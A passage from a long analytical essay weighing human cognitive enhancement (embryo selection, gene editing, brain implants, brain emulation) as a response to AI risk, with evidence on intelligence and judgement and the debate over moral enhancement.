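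The poisoned-water example is supposed to take all such costs into account, because anyone who refuses to add poison has weighed them. But people might refuse simply because poisoning others is wrong, whatever the consequences. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that the cases may differ morally in this way, and say they are considering only consequences. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that opponents can meet the burden of proof in a way that Bostrom and Ord missed, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they think. The test is still a good check on people who object to any change, but it can't establish that enhancement would make AI less dangerous.

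### Which research would speed up

Some AI research scales up ideas that already work, using large data centres and a lot of money. Exploratory research looks for new ideas, and people can do much of it with ordinary computers and conversation. *HIA and X-risk part 2* argues that extra intelligence would help most where good ideas are the bottleneck, so it would help exploratory research more than scaling. That is unfortunate because exploratory research probably does the most to bring powerful AI closer in the long run. It is also hard to regulate, since there is no data centre to detect.

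Greater intelligence would help regulation less. Regulation mostly depends on people explaining the danger, officials and voters understanding it, and governments negotiating, all of which require time more than brilliance. Most of the people who would have to do this are already alive and would get little enhancement.

Alignment research needs brilliant ideas, but it may be worse at turning them into progress than research on making AI more capable. Capabilities researchers can test many ideas in parallel on existing systems and combine the ones that work. Many of the most important alignment problems appear only in systems that do not exist yet, and progress often means learning what cannot work. Benson-Tilsen compares this to P versus NP, a famous problem in computer science, where researchers have proved that whole classes of strategy must fail. A newcomer who does not know those results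 will probably waste time on a strategy that has already been ruled out. So a thousand moderately gifted recruits might help capabilities research a great deal and alignment research very little, while a few extraordinary ones could help both.

Speeding up alignment research and other AI research equally doesn't change which finishes first. Suppose that dangerous AI is 20 years away and a solution to alignment is 40 years away. If enhancement doubles the speed of both, dangerous AI still arrives first, in 10 years instead of 20, and the solution arrives in 20. For the solution to arrive first in this example, alignment research would have to speed up by more than twice the factor that AI research does.

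Benson-Tilsen's general reply is that a society that directs its cleverest people into dangerous work has a serious and difficult problem, which will probably take more brainpower to solve. This might be true in the long run, but the danger could grow faster than the solution. Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger reply. Their plan starts with a halt to AI development, so enhanced researchers would not be racing anybody. However, if inspectors enforced the halt by watching data centres, they would miss much of the exploratory research. How much of the extra intelligence would go to safety therefore depends a lot on whether governments can restrain small groups with ordinary computers.

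Many very intelligent people already exist, and most of them do not work on the danger from AI. A reader of *HIA and X-risk part 2* estimated that 11 million people have an IQ above 145. Ten years ago they might never have thought about AI, but that no longer explains their inaction. The reader concluded that strategic competence, roughly the ability to see what matters most and act on it, has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. If so, enhancement might give people harder strategic problems without making them better at strategy.

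The number is doubtful because it is based on a world average IQ of 100, which is typical of rich, healthy countries. With an average of 90 it would be about one million, though this wouldn't change the argument. A more serious problem is that the argument is based only on how many clever people ignore the danger, with no comparison to everyone else. If one person in a million worked on AI risk, but one in ten thousand of those with an IQ above 145 did, nearly all of the cleverest people would still be ignoring it, yet they would be 100 times as likely as the average person to work on it.

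Benson-Tilsen tentatively suggests that strategic competence requires both high intelligence and other traits that nobody has identified. People who have those traits would achieve much more with a higher IQ. People who lack them can compensate with intelligence and hard work, but only inefficiently. If this is right, enhancement is valuable but would benefit some people more than others, and upbringing and culture matter more than a focus on IQ would suggest.

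### Intelligence without wisdom

*HIA and X-risk part 2* illustrates the worry about wisdom with a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. Not much will go wrong if the child also gains an adult's self-control, but strength alone would be disastrous. Similarly, if the main danger to humanity comes from people competent enough to build a technology but not wise enough to leave it alone, then raising competence by itself makes things worse.

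Benson-Tilsen replies in part 1 that wisdom and judgement are difficult cognitive tasks. Even people with good values need to understand what their choices will do, and spreading better values through a society is another hard problem. More intelligence should help with all of this. That seems right, but it shows only that intelligence contributes to wisdom. Wisdom would also need to grow about as fast as the power that greater intelligence brings.

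Geneticists can look for variants associated with high IQ because many people have taken IQ tests, but there is no such test for wisdom. One reader of part 2 considered this the strongest argument against enhancement. The reader wished for a "WQ test" but thought that collecting enough data with one would take far too long. Wisdom seems easier to teach than other kinds of intelligence, though. Benson-Tilsen agreed that measuring wisdom would be worthwhile, and suggested that better ideas in the surrounding culture, together with some added intelligence, could also make people wiser.

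### What psychologists have measured

Psychologists can at least measure how closely intelligence and good judgement go together in people alive today. The evidence is most favourable on technical achievement. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed Americans who did exceptionally well on reasoning tests as adolescents. Even within the top 1%, those with higher scores went on to earn more doctorates and patents, so there is no sign that extra ability stops being useful at the top of the present range. But a patent may advance a dangerous technology as easily as a safe one, and neither patents nor doctorates are strong evidence of whether somebody would have refused the successor application.

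*Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues, 2021) tested 331 people on problems where a tempting answer breaks the rules of logic or probability. In one kind of problem, the tempting answer is that two things together are more likely than one of them alone. Rationality on these tests correlated at 0.54 with general intelligence, after correction for measurement error. This is a strong relationship by the standards of psychology, but intelligence accounts for only about 29% of the differences in rationality. If the same relationship held when people's IQs were raised, 15 extra points would move an average person to about the 70th percentile of rationality, and 30 points to about the 86th.

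A correlation between intelligence and good judgement does not show that raising intelligence would improve judgement, since both could come from a good education or a comfortable childhood. The economist Chris Dawson tested for causation in *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025). The study took 3,946 English people over 50 and compared their estimates of their chances of living to certain ages with official life tables. The least intelligent 2.5% made errors more than twice as large as the most intelligent 2.5%, according to the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025). Children inherit their parents' gene variants partly by chance, so Dawson could use variants linked to IQ as a natural experiment, and the link between IQ and accuracy held up. This is some of the best evidence for enhancement, particularly by genetic means,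 although it assumes that the variants affect people's forecasts only through IQ.

An earlier study, Dawson's *Looking on the (B)right Side of Life* (2023), is less favourable to intelligent people. It compared what 36,312 people in the UK expected to happen to their finances with what happened to their household income in the following year. Those with the highest cognitive ability were 34.8% less likely to be too optimistic than those with the lowest. They were 22% more likely to be realistic but 53.2% more likely to be too pessimistic, so for many of them excessive pessimism had replaced excessive optimism. This falls short of the accurate self-knowledge that Yudkowsky and Soares hope for, although excessive pessimism might be the better fault in somebody who makes decisions about dangerous technology.

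The results on rationalising are worse for their argument. Myside bias is the tendency to judge evidence in a way that favours one's existing beliefs or one's own group. Stanovich, West and Toplak review the research in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013). In one experiment, they told people that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and 78.4% thought the United States should ban it. Another group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, an American car, and only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. People above the median in intelligence were just as biased as those below it. The researchers found myside bias on 15 other issues, and the more intelligent half was no less biased on any of them.

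Most of these participants were university students. Their intelligence varies less than the general population's, which tends to hide correlations. But other research has found much the same. *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* reports that myside bias strongly affected which false claims people believed, yet had no reliable association with any of 15 measures of individual differences. As *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* describes, even a disposition to take opposing evidence seriously doesn't seem to reduce myside bias. People who have more of that disposition, or are more intelligent, do tend to show less of almost every other bias.

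Some psychologists have suspected that clever people make worse decisions because they are better at inventing arguments for their own side. In *Mind over bias*, Borghi, Tappin and colleagues (2026) had 504 people in the UK rate news messages and found little support for this. People who tended to reflect before answering were, if anything, less biased about politics, though the relationship was probably small.

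At ordinary levels of intelligence, the ability to notice one's own rationalising is among the abilities that IQ predicts least. That ability could still appear in people more intelligent than von Neumann, but this is conjecture, because no such people yet exist to be tested.

More intelligent people do show less bias when an experiment explicitly tells them to set their own beliefs aside. They can keep the argument separate from the belief, but they need a reason to try. BPS's *What intelligence tests miss* describes a similar pattern for framing, anchoring and several other errors, which are largely independent of intelligence when each person sees only one version of the problem and has nothing to alert them to the error. A minister who reads a single safety case is in about that position. Enhanced people might therefore gain a lot from ordinary procedures, such as having to write the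 best case against their own view before they vote.

Forecasting tournaments are closer to the work of government. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, 2015) studied 743 people who made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events over two years. The better forecasters were more intelligent and knew more about politics. But Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (*Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*) credit their team's success in the tournament to training in probability, teamwork, elite teams and better ways of combining forecasts, as well as to finding talented people. The best forecasters also treated forecasting as a skill that takes deliberate practice.

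The top forecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls "superforecasters", had an average IQ of just under 115, or about the 80th percentile, according to *Book Review* (2016), a review of his book *Superforecasting*. Many very intelligent people forecast badly. People's knowledge of the world predicted their accuracy about as well as IQ did.

For the kind of question in these tournaments, training and good teams would improve a government's judgement much sooner than waiting for enhanced humans would. But the questions had answers within two years, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes and practise. Ministers deciding on the successor application would have no such record to learn from. If raw intelligence helps more than practice anywhere, it is probably on decisions like that one, where the advantage is also hardest to test.

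## How human intelligence could be raised, by how much and how soon

Nobody can yet give a person the 30 to 50 extra IQ points that Benson-Tilsen has in mind. The proposed methods act either on embryos or on adults. There is better evidence for the embryo methods, but an enhanced embryo takes about 20 years to grow into an adult whom a government could consult. Adult methods would avoid that wait, but none of them works yet.

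Progress here is easy to overrate because many of the most impressive results restore abilities people had lost. An implant that lets a paralysed man type, for example, gives him back an ability that most people already have. Protecting children from harm also differs from raising normal ability. In a discussion of *New cause area*, a short post by Benson-Tilsen, one reader estimated that a charity working against lead poisoning can raise IQ for less than a dollar a point, and doubted that anything could beat it. Benson-Tilsen thought this would be a fantastic use of money if true, but pointed out that the gain from removing the same lead can't be repeated. The argument for enhanced humans depends on producing people who are more able than today's best.

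### Choosing among embryos

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), a clinic fertilises several eggs and grows the embryos for a few days. It can then read the DNA in a few cells from each embryo and calculate a polygenic score, which adds up thousands of genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it correlates with test results in large studies of adults. The parents have the embryo with the highest score implanted.

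The expected gain over a randomly chosen embryo is

gain = E(n) × 15 × √(R²/2),

where n is the number of embryos and R² is the share of the differences in IQ that the score predicts. The 15 is the standard deviation of IQ. If a score predicts 10% of the differences, its predictions vary across the population with a standard deviation of 15 × √0.10, or 4.7 points.

Embryos from one couple vary less in their scores than the general population does. A child's score is the average of the parents' scores plus a random part, because each parent passes on a random half of their genes. If scores in the population have variance V and people don't choose partners with similar scores, the average of two parents has variance V/2. The next generation also has variance V, so the random part must account for the other V/2. Siblings share the same parental average and differ only in the random part, so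 R² has to be halved, which reduces the gain from 4.7 points to 3.35.

E(n) is how far above average the best of n embryos will typically be, in standard deviations, calculated as the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. For ten embryos it is 1.54, so the gain is 1.54 × 3.35, or about 5 points. The table gives the gain for other numbers of embryos and for better or worse scores.

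| Embryos | E(n) | R² = 0.043 | R² = 0.10 | R² = 0.20 | R² = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 5.5 | 8.4 | 11.9 | 18.8 |

In embryo selection, each additional embryo adds less to the expected gain. *How to Make Superbabies* estimates about 6 IQ points from ten embryos, 10.5 from 100 and only 11.5 from 200, and concludes that very large gains will require a different technique.

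Published estimates differ mainly because they are based on different values of R². In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated a gain of 11.5 points from choosing the best of ten embryos, according to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016). They assumed that the predictable differences between siblings have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which in the formula requires a score that predicts half of all differences in IQ, and no such score exists. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) used an existing score, which predicted 4.3% of the differences in cognitive ability among 919 young Greek men. The researchers paired the men's genomes at random and simulated ten embryos for each of 500 pairs. The simulated gain from choosing the best embryo was about 3 points, or about 2.5 with five embryos, the typical number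 from one round of IVF.

### How good the scores are now

Even this formula gives too high a figure if R² comes from a study of unrelated people. The same research group, Carmi Lab, explains why in *Questions and answers on our paper*. A score works partly because it reflects a person's ancestry, or the parents' behaviour and so the home they provide. A variant that is common in well-off families will be associated with high test results even if it does nothing in the brain. But two embryos from the same couple have the same ancestry and would grow up in the same home, so this part of the score can't help the parents choose between them.

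The remedy is to test the score on siblings. The developers of one recent commercial score did this with 4,642 pairs from UK Biobank, a large British medical database. Across families, the score correlated at 0.41 with results on a short reasoning test, so it predicted 16.4% of the differences, while earlier scores had not passed 10%. Between siblings, the effect fell to 0.36. The test has only 13 questions, and people who take it twice often get rather different results. After correcting for this noise and adding a smaller sample of American children, the developers estimated the effect within families at about 0.45. That is equivalent to predicting 20% of the differences, so choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would gain about 7 IQ points, more than twice what Karavani and colleagues found.

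The developers kept their algorithm secret, so outsiders cannot check how much the score predicts. One of the three reviewers wanted the journal to reject the paper unless the developers disclosed the details. The score is also less useful to people without European ancestry. Its effect was 66% as large among African Americans as among European Americans, and 59% as large in a small sample of East Asian Americans.

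*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* argues that choosing among ten embryos with the best possible polygenic score would gain only about 6 IQ points. This ceiling comes from a large study of siblings, which attributed 14% of the differences in IQ to common genetic variants. An older analysis, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, put the ceiling at 9 points. For comparison, a person's IQ score differs by an average of 8 points when they retake the test a month later.

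The dispute seems to be largely about how unreliable the tests were. If the tests in the sibling study were as unreliable as the 13-question one, the same correction would raise the ceiling from 6 points to nearly 8, about where the new score already is. Any large further gain would then have to come from rare variants, which current scores mostly miss. Karavani and colleagues cite a family study in which rare variants accounted for more than half of the genetic differences in cognitive ability.

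All of these figures are averages, and a particular couple could easily be disappointed. Karavani and colleagues consider average parents choosing among ten embryos with a score that predicts 15% of the differences in IQ. The child's expected IQ is about 106, but even on generous assumptions the 95% range runs from 88 to 125, and the chance of an IQ below 100 is about one in four. The researchers also tested a much better score, for height, in 28 large families with grown children. The child with the highest score was the tallest in only seven families, and in five was shorter than the family's average.

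### What parents can buy

According to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*, Genomic Prediction became the first company to announce a baby chosen by polygenic score in 2021. It tested embryos only for health. Another American company, Nucleus Genomics, then began predicting IQ from Genomic Prediction's data, and a third, Herasight, released an IQ predictor that it says offers a gain of 6 to 9 points. Herasight has accused Nucleus of misleading and unreliable predictions. The essay, whose author declares a conflict of interest, describes such public disputes as mildly reassuring, because companies this quarrelsome would struggle to hide it if nothing worked.

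Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* reports that Nucleus now projects a difference of 14.3 IQ points among ten embryos. If this is the gap between the highest and the lowest, the gain over an average embryo is half of that, or about 7 points. That would be plausible for a genetic score that predicts IQ as well as the best one tested on siblings, but a parent who reads the advertisement could easily expect twice as much.

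Professional bodies are mostly critical of polygenic embryo screening. *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*, a literature review, notes that fertility clinics do not offer it as standard care and that several societies have warned it is not ready. Porneso (2026) reports in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* that professional organisations call the companies' promises premature and reckless, while scientists are divided. Komando (2026) reports in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ* that fertility doctors and geneticists are also urging parents to slow down. The critics are right that nobody has yet seen a selected embryo become a more intelligent adult. The first selected child is only about six, and the parents were choosing for health. But comparisons between adult siblings are fairly good evidence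 that selection would have some effect on intelligence.

A gain of 7 points would make geniuses more common, though it would not turn an average person into one. About one person in 740 has an IQ above 145. If everybody gained 7 points through embryo selection, it would be about one in 200. IVF accounts for 2–3% of American births, or roughly 90,000 children a year. If all of their parents had ten embryos and chose for IQ, perhaps 300 more children a year would have IQs above 145. This figure is optimistic, because many couples have fewer embryos and many would rather choose for health. The first of these children would reach adulthood in the late 2040s.

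### Several generations in a laboratory

Iterated embryo selection would select embryos over many rounds before anyone is born. A laboratory would choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them and turn those cells into eggs and sperm. It would then combine these to make new embryos and repeat the process. *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with first describing the method, in 2009. Shulman and Bostrom expected each round to take six months or less.

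With a score as good as the best one available, each round might add 7 points. Five rounds would then add about 35 points in two and a half years, which is within the range Benson-Tilsen wants. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says genetic technologies might produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived, according to *SRG 4*, another guide to the book.

The total of 35 points assumes the score stays as accurate in the fifth round as in the first. This is doubtful, because selection uses up some of the variation, and the reshuffling of DNA gradually separates the variants in the score from the ones that affect the brain. Geneticists have also measured each variant's small effect in ordinary people, and do not know whether those effects would still add up in somebody with far more favourable variants than anyone alive. To avoid inbreeding, the laboratory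 would need many donors, so the parents would be less closely related to their child than usual, which Shulman and Bostrom thought might put people off.

The main obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. Companies also want this technique for ordinary embryo selection, since it would remove the limit on the number of embryos. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight calls it a priority in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease*. Even if it were ready tomorrow, the first people to benefit would not reach adulthood until around 2050.

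### Editing genes

Gene editing changes the DNA of an embryo directly. *Embryo editing* (2016) describes some practical advantages it has over selection. A clinic can edit a single embryo instead of comparing many. If the best embryo in a selected batch fails to implant, the parents have to use one with a lower score, whereas edited embryos would all have roughly the same improvement.

However, editing requires much more knowledge. A score can predict intelligence well by using a variant that has no effect itself but tends to be inherited along with one that does. Editing the variant that has no effect would not raise intelligence. Thousands of variants influence intelligence, and nearly all have tiny effects. If each successful edit added a fifth of an IQ point, an increase of 30 points would take 150 edits, all in the right places and without damage elsewhere in the genome. Anomaly thinks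 that editing many genes at once may be quite a few years away.

So far, gene editing has not raised human intelligence. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first births from edited embryos in 2018, but he was trying to make the children resistant to HIV. The start-ups now working on embryos also say their first aim is to prevent disease. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) describes how Origin Genomics in New York is trying to show that the benefits of correcting disease genes outweigh the risks. Some supporters would like to use the technology to raise intelligence later.

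The embryo-editing business is still precarious, according to 凤凰网's *胚胎基因编辑商业化未止步* (2026), a Chinese summary of a *Financial Times* report. Bootstrap Bio ran out of money, and Manhattan Genomics broke up after its founders quarrelled over where to operate. Neither announced a scientific breakthrough. One of Manhattan's founders, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics in March. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised nearly $30 million from investors including Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Nucleus is paying for academic research on embryo editing and hopes to sell the procedure eventually.

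### Raising the ability of adults

Drugs work fastest, within hours, but are among the weakest methods. Stimulants such as methylphenidate improve healthy adults' results on tests of memory and attention by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average. If this carried over to IQ, which is doubtful, the gain would be 3 points until the drug wore off. Researchers have also tried passing weak electric currents through the scalp. The reported benefits are mostly small, and other teams have often failed to replicate them.

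A brain-computer interface records the activity of neurons and translates it into commands for a machine, and some interfaces can also stimulate the brain. Neuralink, Elon Musk's company, first put its implant in a person in January 2024. The implant has about a thousand electrodes and lets people with paralysis move a cursor by thinking about it. Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, launched in January 2026 with about $250 million. It hopes to reach many more neurons by using ultrasound and specially designed molecules instead of electrodes in brain tissue.

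These companies have ambitions beyond medicine, but restoring movement is much easier than improving thought. Moving a cursor requires only a rough reading of where someone wants it to go. In *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?*, from their book's online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that ordinary equipment is hard to improve on. Screens already put information into the brain quickly, because the visual system is very good at taking in words, and keyboards and steering wheels work well for output. To do better than a screen, an implant would have to connect new knowledge correctly with a person's existing beliefs and skills, and neuroscientists are still far from knowing how the brain stores any of these.

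Benson-Tilsen argues that adult methods may turn out no faster than genetic ones, because nobody can say how long the missing science will take, even though a working implant could in principle help a minister within months of the operation. Geneticists can learn from the billions of people already alive, each of whom carries a different combination of variants, while a researcher who alters an adult brain might wait a year for one data point. Animals are useful for testing safety but are poor guides to human intelligence. Adult brains have also lost much of the flexibility of children's brains, and the skull and the blood-brain barrier make it hard to deliver drugs, cells or edited genes to enough neurons.

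This argument is strongest against large gains, which may require changes throughout the brain. It is weaker against a lucky discovery, because researchers would not need decades of data to notice a single drug with a big effect. Benson-Tilsen would probably switch from genetics to adult enhancement if somebody funded the latter on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would create a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to think as that brain does. A laboratory would preserve the brain, image it in slices thin enough to show the connections between neurons, and trace those connections. It would then work out how each neuron responds to its inputs and run the resulting model.

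An emulation of an adult would not have to grow up. On fast enough hardware it could do a year's thinking in a week, and its owner could copy it, so a government with a three-week deadline might get a great deal of work from a single expert. Emulation would first increase how fast the expert could think and how many copies could work at once, but the emulation might not be any wiser than the original person.

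In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, or 600,000 times as many. That size makes a human brain hard to emulate, and a wiring diagram also leaves out how strong each connection is and how it changes as the brain learns. Benson-Tilsen expects emulation to work eventually, but to take longer than genetic enhancement and to be very dangerous.

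### Whether any of this could arrive in time

The methods with the best evidence begin with an embryo. A reader of *New cause area* objected that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for 20 to 25 years. If AI that can outthink humanity arrives within 15 years, the child will be no older than 15 at the time. At the recent rate of doubling, the length of software task that the best AI systems can complete would more than quadruple in the nine months between conception and birth.

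AI could also speed up the biological research, for example by helping researchers build better polygenic scores or work out how to grow eggs from stem cells. But it can't do much to shorten childhood, which accounts for most of the delay.

Benson-Tilsen accepts that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if such AI came within 15 years, but thinks nobody should be more than 80% confident that it will. One reason is that today's systems may get most of their ability from imitating human writing, and may still lack much of the intelligence that produced it. This is disputed, and the growing share of AI research done by AI makes a long wait less likely. But Benson-Tilsen's main argument does not depend on a long wait being likely.

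If dangerous AI has a 5% chance of arriving in each year that it has not already arrived, humanity has a 12.9% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of getting through 40 years without it and a 7.7% chance of getting through 50. If more investment in enhancement gave humanity a way out of the danger in year 40 instead of year 50, the chance of avoiding catastrophe would therefore rise by 5.2 percentage points. With a 10% chance each year, the gain would still be about one percentage point. Benson-Tilsen considers even that very valuable when the threat is extinction, particularly since so few people work on enhancement.

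The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that enhanced people would certainly find the way out. If they had a one in four chance of finding it, the benefits would drop to 1.3% and 0.2%. In the same model, the chance that dangerous AI arrives within 20 years is 64% at the lower rate and 88% at the higher one. So enhancement could be worth some money and talent, but it would be a poor thing for a government to rely on.

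Raising human intelligence becomes more valuable if governments can delay AI. Benson-Tilsen points out that a pause only buys time, which people have to use to make the world safer. If enhancement is the way to end the pause safely, getting it a year earlier is worth as much as extending the pause by a year. Work on enhancement would therefore have to start well before the pause was secure, because laboratory work takes years and children take years to grow up.

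Yudkowsky and Soares agree that humanity should pursue enhancement, but reject any plan for enhanced people to compete with AI. They compare such a plan to building cyborg horses in 1908 to race against the Model T. A cyborg horse is possible in principle, but engineers would have built much faster cars long before they could make one. An implant that let a person control ten computers at once would not help much against an AI system that could control a million and think ten thousand times faster. They also worry that if scientists partly worked out how the brain stores thoughts, AI developers might use the discovery before doctors could.

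This seems right about a race, because engineers can copy or enlarge an AI system much more easily than a brain. Enhanced people could still be useful during a halt, but the ministers would have to keep refusing the successor application for at least 20 years to get their help.

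## What could go wrong with enhanced people

Suppose the ministers hold out for 20 years, and a team of enhanced researchers then tells them that a new AI design is safe. The ministers can't follow the proof, so they are in much the same position as the uninformed boss who signs whatever her subordinate proposes, except that the researchers are far cleverer than the ministers. Enhancement therefore helps only if enhanced people are easier to trust than AI systems.

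*Why would making humans smarter help?*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, describes humans as "pre-aligned" because the cleverest people alive have the same basic social motives as everybody else. Yudkowsky and Soares expect modestly enhanced people to have essentially the same brain architecture and emotions too, but they see an enormous difference between people and even an AI system trained to sound like them. Enhanced researchers would need only enough intelligence to work out how to build a safe superintelligence, so nobody would have to stay sane while their mind grew millions of times larger.

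People who undergo enhancement should be visibly altruistic from the start, their intelligence should rise slowly, and they should work in a well-designed institution with good incentives. Even under these conditions, Yudkowsky and Soares say it is reasonable to worry about a power grab.

Human values are also a fairly low bar, since tyrants have them, and a decent person can see a danger clearly and still press on, as von Neumann did. *The Ethics and Security Challenge of Gene Editing*, in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, recounts that he came home from Los Alamos in early 1945, woke in a panic and told his wife that he and his colleagues were creating a monster that would change history, "provided there is any history left". But he thought it would be unethical for scientists to hold back from what they knew to be feasible, and his biographer says he left the ethical and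 security decisions to politicians. A team of people like him might understand the successor application perfectly and still hand the decision back to the ministers.

### Whether the values would last

The premise is safest for a child whose parents chose among ordinary embryos. They could have had the same child by luck, and current genetic scores leave at least 80% of the differences in IQ unexplained. *Downside risks of genomic selection* (2022) still lists many ways such selection could go wrong, even though its author, Benson-Tilsen, co-founded a non-profit that promotes human genetic engineering (Undark, 2026). For example, some variants that raise IQ might also lower kindness, and nobody can correct for this without a genetic score for kindness.

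The size of this side effect depends on r, the genetic correlation between IQ and kindness. If the two traits are equally heritable, raising IQ by d standard deviations changes kindness by roughly r × d standard deviations. Suppose r is −0.2, an invented figure (the true one could be positive). A gain of 7 IQ points would then move an average child to about the 46th percentile of kindness, a change too small for parents to notice. A gain of 50 points would move the child to about the 25th. A side effect that is trivial at today's strength of selection could therefore be serious at the strength the plan needs.

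Values could also drift for reasons that have little to do with genes. Perhaps people are kind while they depend on one another but become cruel once they no longer need anyone's help. Benson-Tilsen also worries that enhanced people might mostly marry each other and slowly lose touch with everybody else's values. These are only possibilities, and Benson-Tilsen expects people selected for intelligence to make moral progress.

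An institution choosing an adult for an implant could pick someone who has given up power before, which it can't do with an embryo. But the surgery would alter the brain that produced that behaviour. No implant yet raises intelligence, so the nearest evidence comes from much weaker interventions. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* concludes that stimulating the brain through the skull would more likely shift some of a person's moral decisions than improve all of them. Colleagues might easily miss a partial shift, and so might the person, because they would be using their altered judgement to look for it.

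An accurate brain emulation would start with the values of the person it copies, but it could change quickly and drastically. If it does a year's thinking in a week, it lives through 52 years in one calendar year, perhaps mostly in the company of its own copies. Its operator could edit it, or run a thousand variants and keep the one that objects least, which is uncomfortably close to how developers train AI systems. In *Genomic emancipation*, Benson-Tilsen warns that people who delete part of their faculty of humane judgement can't use that part to notice the mistake. Benson-Tilsen is writing about genes and thinks such radical changes are unlikely to be feasible soon, but they would be much easier to make in software.

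The reasons for trusting enhanced people apply best to embryo selection, which is slow and has weak effects, and they hardly apply to a heavily edited brain emulation.

### Who should have access

A small enhanced group could seize power even if its values stayed the same, because it could outplan the officials supervising it. Benson-Tilsen also suggests that the first large cohort might form a close community and that society might struggle to regulate its members, though he predicts neither.

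Ordinary people already find ways around the rules. The Center for Genetics and Society, a campaign group, says in *The Social and Political Dangers of Human Germline Interventions* that more than 40 countries formally prohibit heritable changes to human genes. Modifying an embryo with the intention of a birth is illegal in the United States, yet KQED discusses a newspaper investigation into several Californian start-ups that are trying to do it. *Genomic emancipation* treats this sort of defiance as a reason to go ahead openly. It argues that bans leave the field to people who are reckless or rich enough to evade them, whereas early use of weak methods would let society find problems while they are small. This is a decent argument for gradual embryo selection, but it gives little support to a sudden jump of 50 points.

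Yudkowsky and Soares's conditions imply restricted access, because somebody has to judge who is altruistic enough. Whoever judges this gains a lot of power. Benson-Tilsen raises the possibility of a government choosing children for obedience or willingness to do violence. An official could do this while sincerely believing they were selecting for good character.

Benson-Tilsen's case for enhancement assumes open access. Withholding enhancement would be hard to justify morally and would provoke conflict, and strictly controlling access looks impractical. The same genetic methods prevent disease, which gives everyone a claim to them. Open access is harder to defend on safety grounds, because nobody can guarantee that only good people will become more capable.

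A government could perhaps combine the two by letting any family use enhancement and restricting only who can work as a researcher. It would recruit researchers from enhanced adults, whose characters it could observe. This would spread the ability more widely and still require researchers to be visibly altruistic, but the rejected candidates would be just as clever as those hired. For now, investors and customers have more influence than any such plan. The Hastings Center notes that money for embryo editing increasingly comes from people openly interested in "optimization", including of intelligence.

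### Cleverer but no kinder

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in 2008, and again in their book *Unfit for the Future* (2012), that raising intelligence alone could make a catastrophe more likely. They say it is easier to harm people than to benefit them to the same extent. Scientific progress keeps giving small groups new ways to harm millions, and among billions of people, a few will want to use them. More intelligent people would speed up that progress. No biological method can yet make people moral enough to prevent such harm, and they think none is likely soon. Until one exists, they consider scientific progress to be in one respect for the worse, and believe cognitive enhancement adds to the danger. They think moral enhancement should be compulsory if a safe and effective form is ever developed.

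A simple model shows why numbers matter so much here. If N people are able to cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent chance p of doing it in a given year, the chance that somebody does is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

If p is one in a million, a thousand such people pose a risk of 0.1% a year, and a million pose a risk of 63%. Moral enhancement that halved everybody's p would reduce the latter only to 39%, and getting back to 0.1% would take a thousandfold reduction in p. The model therefore supports the worry about open access, but it also gives reason to doubt that moral enhancement would be an adequate remedy.

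The philosopher John Harris disputes most of the argument, and in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010) he denies that harming people is easier than helping them. His example is Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in 2009 tackled a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board, and probably saved them all. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, reply that most drivers could kill several people on any day but may never have a chance to save as many. Ending smallpox took a ten-year campaign that had to reach every country, while spreading it deliberately would be much quicker. Persson and Savulescu seem to be right, because a life depends on many conditions and removing any one of them is enough to end it.

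Harris is more convincing on where danger comes from. The astronomer Martin Rees has warned that in a connected world, foolish people can do harm on a global scale. Making people kinder would not stop an incompetent person from causing a disaster, but making them more intelligent might. Harris also objects that while everyone waited for a moral treatment that may never work, people would go on dying of diseases that faster science could have cured.

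Persson and Savulescu answer that they never asked for cognitive enhancement to stop. They want both cognitive and moral enhancement, with some of the faster scientific progress going towards the moral kind. In *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, Gordon and Ragonese extend Harris's point, arguing that opposing cognitive enhancement would also threaten the development of moral enhancement. The two sides now disagree more about whether raising intelligence would be enough than about whether to do it.

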